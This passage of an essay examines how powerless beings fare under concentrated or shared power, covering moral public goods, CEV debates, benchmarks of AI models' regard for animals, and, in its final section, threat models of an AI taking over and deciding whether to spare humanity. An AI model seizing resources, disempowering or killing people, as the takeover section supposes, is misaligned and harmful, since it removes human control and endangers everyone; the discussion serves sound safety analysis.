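Even an agreement that works may not help people without power. Forethought considers nationalists who value a benefit to their nation at a hundredth of a private benefit, and the good of everyone at a ten-thousandth. If a billion of them agreed to contribute to their nation, each would get the equivalent of 10 million private units for every unit they gave up. If they instead joined an agreement among all 10 billion people in the world to promote the wider good, each would get only a million. They would therefore prefer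 the national agreement, which would give nothing to foreigners without power, even though every nationalist cared about them slightly.

People who share a hatred can also pool their resources to act on it. If a million people would each like to see a despised group suffer, but not enough to spend much on it, they can agree to contribute a little each, just as they could for a kind project. Forethought mentions excessive punishment of wrongdoers as an example. It expects the good effects of such agreements to be larger overall, reasoning that most people's values are not directly opposed. That seems plausible for humanity as a whole, but a group that most power-holders disliked could still be harmed.

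### One altruist in ten thousand

The cases so far assumed that everyone cares a little. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* also considers the opposite case, in which a few people care intensely about distant galaxies and hardly anyone else cares about them. It calls people "bodhisattvas" (here, "altruists") if they have the right values and want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings of many kinds. Most other people, called "easygoers" in the model, want a pleasant life near home and have little use for the rest of the universe.

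Suppose there is an auction of all the resources in space. The easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours, but the remote galaxies stay cheap, so even one altruist can buy an enormous number of them. If one person in 10,000 is an altruist, the chance of finding at least one among *N* randomly chosen power-holders is

1 − (0.9999)ᴺ.

The chance that a group of power-holders includes at least one altruist is about 0.1 per cent for a group of 10, about 10 per cent for a thousand and about 63 per cent for 10,000. A group of more than 100,000 almost certainly includes one.

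Altruists may have rivals who want remote galaxies for purposes the altruists consider worthless, such as filling them with copies of themselves or leaving them as untouched wilderness. The two groups then divide the galaxies in proportion to their numbers. If rivals are as common as altruists, the altruists can expect about 43 per cent of the remote galaxies when there are 10,000 power-holders, and never more than half with any number of power-holders. If more than a tenth of power-holders are rivals, a few altruists achieve very little by buying galaxies, and an agreement on shared goods becomes more important.

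Nobody knows how common altruists are. Forethought multiplies rough guesses for the share of people who are committed enough, reflect in the right way, and start from the right moral intuitions, and gets estimates from one in four to one in a million. It assumes rivals are probably about as common as altruists, give or take a factor of a thousand.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for Forethought, gives reason to expect that altruists would have more rivals for resources. They think that wealth and reflection could lead many people to want unlimited resources for non-altruistic reasons. Their rough guess is that altruists of the relevant kind would be about ten times as common among people who want unlimited resources as in the whole population. If one person in 10,000 is such an altruist, altruists would still be only one in a thousand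 of the people bidding for remote galaxies. If this is right, the altruists would get about 0.1 per cent rather than 50 per cent, and the argument for counting on a rare saint would be much weaker.

If an altruist buys galaxies, that also does not protect anyone who lives in someone else's. He can create happy beings where nobody else wants to go, but if another power-holder mistreats beings under his own control, the altruist has to pay him to stop, as Ann had to pay Ben to stay out of the shed.

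Having more power-holders also raises the chance of disaster. Forethought calls a power-holder a destroyer if he would wreck most of what others value, perhaps by spreading through space as fast as possible and wasting most of what he found there, or by threatening to destroy the universe unless the others gave in to him. If one person in a million is a destroyer, the chance that a group of power-holders includes at least one is about 1 per cent for a group of 10,000 and 63 per cent for a group of a million. The group is almost certain to include an altruist long before it reaches a million, so the people added later mostly increase the danger. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that a single person could do such damage, because others would probably see it coming and prevent it.

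Forethought estimates that the best number of power-holders is between 10,000 and a million. The lower figure comes from allowing for destroyers. The higher one comes from the likely number of altruists and from a guess that people value shared goods between a millionth as much as their private goods and equally. The model leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the sort of people who tend to seize it, and Forethought expects that including them would raise the number. All these figures depend heavily on guesses, but a group of ten is far below all of them. For this reason, Forethought worries more about coups by small groups than about growing inequality of wealth.

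The estimate also assumes that power-holders differ as much as people picked at random from humanity. People who carried out a coup together would probably have similar backgrounds and already agree about a good deal. Suppose that 10,000 power-holders belong to 100 groups and that everyone in a group has the same values. The chance that at least one of them is an altruist then falls from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent, the same as for 100 people picked at random. A group of similar people might consist entirely of altruists, but if it did not, its members could do very little to correct one another.

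Forethought thinks disagreement among equals might also improve what power-holders want. A dictator may hear only from AI systems that flatter him and people who depend on him and dare not contradict him. Ten to a hundred power-holders with different views could at least argue with one another. People without power could argue too, but Forethought points out that they might rely on the goodwill of the powerful and be afraid to press too hard. Cara, who laughs at Ann's jokes to keep her dinner, is unlikely to tell Ann that she is mistaken about what Cara needs.

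### Would abundance make the powerful kind?

If everyone with power is extremely rich, it may not matter much whether their sympathies are weak. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the people who make decisions after advanced AI to be millions or even billions of times richer than people are now. As most people get richer, their desire to spend more on themselves fades faster than their desire to do good for others. Even a very weak wish to help could therefore end up determining how they use most of their wealth.

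For instance, suppose a ruler's satisfaction from spending on himself equals the square root of the number of dollars he spends, and each dollar he spends on others adds a thousandth of a unit. He will spend the first $250,000 on himself, because up to that point another dollar spent on himself adds more satisfaction than a dollar spent on others. With no change in his character, he would give nothing if he had $200,000 and all but $250,000 if he had $1 billion.

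The argument depends on the ruler running out of things to want for himself, and Moorhouse and MacAskill see no guarantee that he will. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, collect galaxies as a hobby, or build ever more shrines to himself. Two rulers might each want more monuments than the other, which no amount of wealth can give them both. If the ruler in the example valued even one such thing at more than a thousandth of a unit per dollar, he would spend on it everything he would otherwise have given away.

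The way very rich people give now is not encouraging either. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the total wealth of the world's billionaires at about $16 trillion. A 5 per cent annual return on that would be $800 billion a year. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Within rich countries, richer people do not clearly give away a larger share of their money. Today's billionaires may be saving to give later, and they are poor by the standards of the imagined future, but they already have far more than they could spend on comforts.

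Davidson's rulers would have truthful AI advisers. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a world dictator would learn from such advisers what was truly good and then do it, as some readers of their drafts expected. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve what they already want. A ruler could avoid asking what morality required, or he could learn exactly what it required and still prefer his shrines.

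However, Forethought is asking how to make the whole universe go nearly as well as it could, and bare survival takes much less than that. Cara needs 4 sacks to survive. In the earlier model, Ann gives her 6.25 even when Ann rules alone, because Ann cares a lot about Cara's first few sacks. Ann would give the same amount whether the machine brought in a hundred sacks or a million. If a lone ruler had ordinary feelings about people starving, those who depended on him might live quite comfortably while he used nearly everything else for himself.

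That is probably the best argument for expecting abundance to protect existing people. It is weaker for beings who do not arouse such feelings, and weaker still if a ruler's sympathy does not grow with the number who need it. Cara would also remain dependent on Ann's goodwill.

### When numbers do not matter

Some people may set aside a fixed part of their income for others. Forethought notes that when people learn that a charity does far more good than they had thought, they rarely give a much larger share of what they have. An agreement that multiplied the effect of every dollar would not lead such people to give more. If every owner gave away 5 per cent, ten million owners would give the same total as one owner of everything.

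The number of power-holders would still affect the risk. If half of all people gave 10 per cent and the other half gave nothing, a million power-holders would give away about 5 per cent between them. With a single ruler, the average would be the same, but the powerless would be equally likely to get 10 per cent or nothing.

In other cases one ruler may be better for the powerless than many. Suppose each extra sack of the harvest matters less to its owner, again following a square root, and Ann and Ben each care about Cara half as much as about themselves. If each has 50 sacks and they make no agreement, each leaves some of the giving to the other, and Cara gets about 11. If Ann owns all 100, she gives Cara 20, because she has plenty left for herself. If Ann and Ben can bind each other, Cara gets 33. Forethought finds the same order for a whole class of preferences in which each extra unit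 matters less in this way. The powerless do worst when power is spread among people who cannot cooperate, better under one ruler, and best when power is spread among people who can cooperate.

Forethought also describes a case in which a lone ruler leaves more for the powerless than any group would. Suppose that everyone wants only one house for themselves, but wants it more than anything they could achieve for others, even with everyone's help. One ruler would build a house and give away the rest of the resources, while a thousand rulers would first build a thousand houses. The powerless would get less from the thousand, but only slightly less if there were enough resources for a million houses.

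For the preferences Forethought tried, agreements often increased spending on shared goods and never reduced it, but spreading power sometimes did reduce it. So the case for spreading power widely rests mainly on whether people can make binding agreements, and on how far they would keep spending on themselves as their wealth grew without limit. Forethought says it is very unsure about the second point.

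### Trade and threats

People who share no goals can also gain by trading. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society in which most people want a comfortable life in the Milky Way, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the small group gets all the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Very capable AI could find such deals and make sure that both sides keep to them.

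Trade might protect powerless beings that most power-holders ignore. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of digital minds, which people might create in huge numbers and could design never to complain. If most power-holders did not care about these minds but could treat them well while giving up little, the few who did care could offer them something in exchange for doing so. As with the rule against kicking dogs, this works best where people gain almost nothing from cruelty. It works badly if both sides want all the same resources for incompatible purposes, because neither can then offer the other anything without giving up resources it wants.

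For trade to protect the powerless, someone with power must also care about them. Moorhouse and MacAskill list concentrated power as a main obstacle, because a very small group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. Widely shared power can also be an obstacle if the majority bans something that matters only to a minority. If ten thousand of a million power-holders cared about the powerless, they could pay for many protections through trade, but they might lose every vote if each question were decided by simple majority.

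Carers can bargain for protection, but others can also use bargaining to threaten them. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. This is the hostage effect again, with whole populations in Cara's place. If Bob gives in, he has fewer resources left to help animals. If he refuses and Alice carries out her threat, the animals are worse off than if Bob had never cared about them.

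Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could outweigh much of the good in the future, particularly if suffering counts for more than happiness or takes fewer resources to produce. They add that good people may be less willing to make threats, and so may lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. They are not sure that those in power could agree on a legal system that reliably prevented this.

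One advantage of concentrated power is that a lone ruler has nobody to threaten him, so nobody has a reason to hurt his subjects to influence him. The animals in the example might be safer under a ruler mildly fond of them than in a world where Alice and Bob both had armies. But this advantage helps them little if Alice is the ruler and likes eating meat. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even when this requires some sacrifice, but they still consider concentrated power an obstacle to a good future.

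### A dictator with distant partners

Evidential decision theory might give a dictator a reason to care about shared goods even if no one around him holds power. On this theory, you should choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out, including things you do not cause. Two people who think in very similar ways will often make the same choice even if they can never communicate, so one person's decision to share is evidence that the other has shared too.

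The universe may be so large that it contains enormous numbers of beings who think somewhat like our dictator but are too far away for any signal to reach. According to Forethought, if he spends his resources on copies of himself, he learns that many of these beings are probably making copies of themselves too, which is worth almost nothing to him. If he spends on something that he and they all value, he learns that they are probably doing that too, and he values what each of them creates. Researchers call this evidential cooperation in large worlds.

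For the ruler with *m* at 1/1,000, the shared good is the better choice if, among the beings whose choices resemble his, those who share his wider values outnumber those who also want the same private things by more than a thousand to one. Forethought thinks the ratio could be vastly greater. The beings need not be very similar to him, because a weak connection with an immense number of them can matter more than a strong one with a few. He also gains nothing by hoping that the others will contribute while he does not, since his refusal would be evidence that they had refused too.

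This would remove much of the disadvantage of concentrated power, because a dictator on Earth would have as many distant partners as a parliament would. But it works only if he accepts a disputed theory of how to make decisions and believes his choices are connected with those of beings he will never meet. Forethought's own writers disagree about how large the effect would be. The dictator would also be promoting whatever he and his distant partners all valued. That might be happiness, but it might be knowledge or survival and have little to do with the people he ruled. If he came to doubt the theory, nobody on Earth could hold him to the agreement, because he would not have made it with anyone there.

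## AI systems built on human preferences

An AI that served a dictator would protect the powerless only as far as the dictator wanted. Many designers would rather build one that served everybody, but they would have to decide whom to include. If they included only humans, animals would depend on human sympathy, as they do in a contractarian bargain.

The best-known plan for such a system comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI far more capable than its makers. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) suggested that the system should do what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so anyone who wants to help Fred will give him B. The AI would make the same kind of correction for everyone alive and act where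 the corrected wishes agreed. The strength and clarity of wishes would count as well as the number of people who held them, so a strong, settled wish among 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

### Why start with humans only?

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to start from the wishes of people then alive, who could decide, once better informed, whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account that he edited, defends leaving animals out at the start. It argues that we could be wrong about whether mammals matter morally, but that if they do, people who knew more and thought longer would presumably realise it and want them protected. It adds that nobody knows what a better-informed animal would want, and that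 it might be something horrible.

This is the contractarian's reply again, except that the people whose sympathies are relied on are better informed. Reflection might well make people kinder, since many shoppers have never seen inside a hen shed. But information was not enough in the Bonn experiment, where nearly half of the students took 10 euros knowing that a mouse would be killed as a result.

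Arbital also gives a bargaining reason for counting people but not other mammals. Mammals are not paying for the project and will not get angry if it leaves them out, whereas people might fight over an AI that ignored them. Counting every living person is a simple rule that people could all agree on. Anyone who wants animals protected can then use part of her own influence to protect them.

Babies, and remote tribes who have never heard of AI, have no power over the project either, but Arbital includes them. It argues that ignoring them would be unkind, that they will live in the future the AI creates, and that their relatives might take offence. Only the point about relatives is indirect protection, and the other two could also be made for a calf. A reader commenting under the page raises the opposite worry. If the purpose is to avoid a fight, the natural course is to give each person enough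 influence to have no reason to start one, which would give researchers, investors and regulators far more than an equal share. So bargaining power alone does not justify counting all humans equally, and designers who appeal to something else need a reason other than bargaining power to leave animals out.

### How much a minority could protect

Arbital expects that a few people who strongly objected to hurting animals could prevent it, because hardly anyone would gain much from hurting them in a world with such advanced AI. That is plausible for meat. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* mentions meat grown from cells and animal bodies without brains, and if people could have the same dinner without the suffering, those who care about animals would need to offer them very little to switch. The claim is less plausible where people want live animals. *Animal welfare concerns are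 dominated by post ASI futures* raises the possibility that some people, however well informed, would want to keep parts of nature wild or live a pastoral life among real animals. Wild animals often starve or get eaten, and anyone who wanted to stop that would be opposing something many people love.

Yudkowsky himself described a worse case, in which only 20 per cent of humanity would turn out to be kind on reflection. The rest might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since this would not harm anybody who had a vote. He called this "a real possibility", but he refused to guard against it with a bill of rights, because he did not trust himself or any other programmer to choose the rights. He would allow only an off switch, to be used while the AI could still be stopped.

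Arbital's later version adds a check by the people who contributed to the project. If they would reject the result once their own wishes were corrected, the AI tries again without whatever part of humanity would ignore everyone else's welfare if it had unchecked power. That would remove the worst bargainers, but the created minds would still depend on how much the remaining people cared about them.

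A minority can also do harm, depending on the disagreement point. Yudkowsky had drawn on a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which, if negotiations fail, each party has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people would use that power to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 and an empty one 0, this lottery is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to the other 99 per cent. They would do better to give the 1 per cent the whole future in return for no hell, which would leave them with 0. Thomas Cederborg pointed out the problem, and in 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to Arbital agreeing that nobody should use such a lottery as the disagreement point.

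### Counting animals directly

Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes that the AI work out the corrected wishes of every sentient being, including animals and any digital minds that can suffer. It would count future beings as soon as they came into existence. He asks readers to imagine an AI that extrapolated only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive whose company built it. Perhaps men, after long reflection, would care about women's interests as much as their own. Nobody would think that a good enough reason to leave women out. (James Mill did think so, about Parliament.)

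Moret argues that animals would be at greater risk than women. People feel less for beings who are unlike them, and they have treated farm animals far worse than most groups have treated other humans. Digital minds might be worse off still, because people could copy them cheaply in enormous numbers, and they might have no way to resist or to convince anyone that they were suffering. If the AI counted the victims' own wishes, their wish for the suffering to stop would count against it even if no human cared. He makes the same point about predators, since the AI would count the wishes of a fox's prey as well as the fox's own.

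The main reply is that this builds a contested moral view into the AI. Arbital asks why programmers should listen to someone who wants animals protected automatically rather than to someone who does not. In the harvest story, this would be like giving Cara a share before Ann and Ben began to bargain, so that Ann could help her without giving anything up, which Ben might call unfair. The view is also more demanding than it looks. Moret would include any being with a real chance of sentience, and there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for each person. If ants were included and every being counted equally, human wishes would hardly matter.

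Moret answers that leaving animals out also builds in a moral view. Designers can let the AI work out many things, but they have to tell it whose wishes to start from. If people had made this choice a few centuries ago, they would have left out many powerless humans and thought it natural. He is right that neither including nor excluding animals is neutral, but that does not show which is correct.

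A practical difficulty is that a squirrel able to follow a moral argument would be very different from an actual squirrel. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about infants, whose extrapolated wishes might not include growing into human adults. Moret admits we have no idea what such a squirrel would want. But an AI could give weight to the squirrel's interest in not being in pain without knowing this, much as Barry thought someone could represent a monkey.

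If Moret's proposal worked, it would protect animals even after people lost interest in them, which no standing granted by people has done so far. But people would first have to agree to build the system, and Moret concedes that pressing for it could provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. He also worries about near misses, such as an AI that valued digital minds and created huge numbers of them, but failed to notice that they were suffering. He therefore does not claim that, all things considered, anyone should try it.

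### A basic concern, and who writes it down

A more modest proposal would probably meet less resistance. In *AI Alignment* (2025), Tse, Moret and two colleagues, including the philosopher Peter Singer, argue that developers should give AI systems at least a basic level of concern for animals, so that the systems avoid harming animals when this does not involve significant costs. Like the rule against kicking dogs, this would not affect most farming. In reply to a critical commentary by Coghlan and Parker, the same four wrote in *Navigating AI-Animal Alignment* (2026) that developers should go further as this becomes feasible and desirable.

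Some developers already publish what they want their systems to value. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude gives a long list of things for Claude to weigh, including the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's corresponding document, the Model Spec, frames its most basic commitments around human safety and human rights. An item in a list may carry little weight against a customer's request, and either company can rewrite its document at any time.

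In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill agreed that a few people in a few companies now decide the character of AI systems. He would like AI to have some concern for society, but only of a broad and uncontroversial kind. That would probably include concern about cruelty to animals, but not about killing them for food.

### Tractors and travel agents

Researchers have begun to measure how much today's models will give up to spare an animal. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models each ran a pair of tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal stood in the way, the model could drive over it with no penalty or go round it, which usually used 2 units of fuel from a tank of about 200. Each model played 30 shifts under instructions that listed morality as one of the things the team was scored on, but did not define it or mention how to treat animals.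 It then played the same 30 shifts without the reference to morality.

With that reference, the share of encounters in which a model drove over the animal ranged from 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 98.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini. Of the six models that reasoned before answering, five stayed below 6 per cent with the reference, but all six exceeded 84 per cent without it. Every model steered round nearly all the rocks, which would have damaged the tractor, so difficulty with the controls does not explain these results. Terra also harvested the most corn, so avoiding the animals did not ruin the harvest.

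Even when the instructions mentioned morality, adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 3 to 18 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4 to 39. Irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect. The models may have treated the animals as pieces in a game, so these figures are weak evidence of what they would do with a real tractor. But they suggest that a model's regard for animals can depend on a sentence that its deployer may leave out.

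All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. Brazilek and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were protecting the farmer's property more than the animals. If so, the models spared farm animals like the pig more often than wild animals like the opossum because farm animals have an owner, which is the same reason Carruthers gave for not harming your dog or your car.

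*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier test in which ten models booked outings for customers who did not mention animal welfare. For example, a customer might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, where the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. Each model made 156 choices across 13 situations, with the prices, ratings and order of the options varied. Picking at random would have avoided harmful outings 65 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 each did so only 19 per cent of the time.

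The researchers had written the harmful option to fit the request best, so a low score may show only that the model put the customer first. Scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points when the instructions came from a travel company that said it cared about animals. Without such instructions, the models did better on activities whose effects on animals get more public attention. They avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent. The pattern is tentative because there were only 13 situations, but it is what one would expect if models had learned their sympathies from people. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) similarly reports that models were good at recognising discrimination against animals but often treated it as acceptable, especially when the victims were farm animals.

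### When humans are the powerless party

If AI systems took control of the world, people would be in Cara's position, and their protection would depend on whether the AI cared about them, meaning only that its aims gave some weight to how they fared, whatever it felt. In the 2023 essay "But why would the AI kill us?", Nate Soares, who led the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, argued that an AI with aims that gave people no such weight would have reason to take the matter and energy they live on and to stop them from building a rival AI.

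Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose essay on moral public goods was discussed earlier, replied that if AI took over, the chance of billions of deaths was closer to 50 per cent than to 99. He argued that sparing people would take so little of the AI's resources that even very slight concern for them might be enough. The argument then turned to an AI willing to spend a trillionth of its resources on respecting the wishes of weaker beings. A trillionth of the Sun's output is roughly 20 times as much energy as humanity now uses.

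Whether such concern would arise is the easiest part to be hopeful about. Christiano pointed out that humans have some of it, although evolution did not select for kindness to strangers. AI systems also learn from a vast amount of human writing, and developers train them to help people far more than to spare animals. Soares thought that human kindness arose because our ancestors lived in small groups and needed one another, and that training an AI would not repeat that history. The tractor results give his view some support. The models seldom went round a pig when morality wasn't mentioned, even though doing so required almost no sacrifice.

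An AI that cares slightly about humans might also care about the wrong thing. Yudkowsky warned in 2004 that an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Soares similarly argued that leaving existing people free to live as they wish is only one of a great many things that an AI shaped by human data might come to care about a little. Human affection goes wrong in this way too. People who adore pugs have bred them with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. An AI might be fond of people and keep them docile, or prefer improved versions of them. In the terms used for Ann and Cara, it would have a preference about humans but not sympathy for them.

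Even the right kind of concern might lose to the AI's other aims. In 2024 Yudkowsky compared humanity's position with asking Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, for $77. That is about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of his fortune, the same fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth, and Arnault won't give it to you just because he can afford it. The comparison is a little unfair, since Arnault would run out of money if he gave $77 to everyone who asked, whereas an AI would have only one humanity to provide for. Arnault and his company did pledge 200 million euros to rebuild Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire, but they did so because they cared about that cathedral, which supports Yudkowsky's point that being able to afford a gift is not enough reason to give it.

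An AI that cares a trillionth as much about people as about itself also might not give them a trillionth of its resources. Ann gave Cara nothing when she valued each of Cara's sacks at nine tenths of one of her own. Likewise, an AI that always had a use for more energy, and valued each unit for humans at a trillionth of a unit for itself, would give humans nothing, however rich it became.

People do better if the AI's concern for them is strongest for the first few units they receive. Suppose this concern follows the square root used for Ann, and that giving people the Sun's entire output would be worth a trillionth as much to the AI as keeping it all. People would then get about 100 watts in total, which is what one human body runs on. For the AI to leave the Earth its sunlight, the fraction would have to be about one in 24,000 instead of one in a trillion. The AI might also want people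 to survive, and value that more than whatever it could do with the Earth. It would then spare them even if it didn't care about them in any other way.

An AI would give up more by sparing people early on than it would later. At first the Earth is all it has, and working around people would slow it down, but once it controls many stars, the Earth is a tiny part of what it has. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems, stressed that many people could die in the takeover or in the rapid industrial growth that followed, even if the AI would have preferred them to live.

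Others have looked for carers outside the Earth. Soares allowed that an AI might keep records of human minds to sell to aliens who cared about us. David Matolcsi suggested in 2024 that if humanity keeps control in some other possible future, people there could simulate AIs that had just taken over and reward those that spared humans. An AI that could not rule out being in such a simulation might give up one planet for a chance of the reward. This is like Ann's offer to Ben about the shed, except that Ben cannot see the carer and has to believe that one exists.

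It is safer to make an offer before any takeover, while people still have something the AI wants. MacAskill suggests training AI systems to be averse to risk, so that a system that turned out to have the wrong aims would prefer a certain small gain to a gamble on seizing everything. Even if it did not care about people, it would then have reason to make a deal with them and keep it, as long as they could still make a takeover fail.
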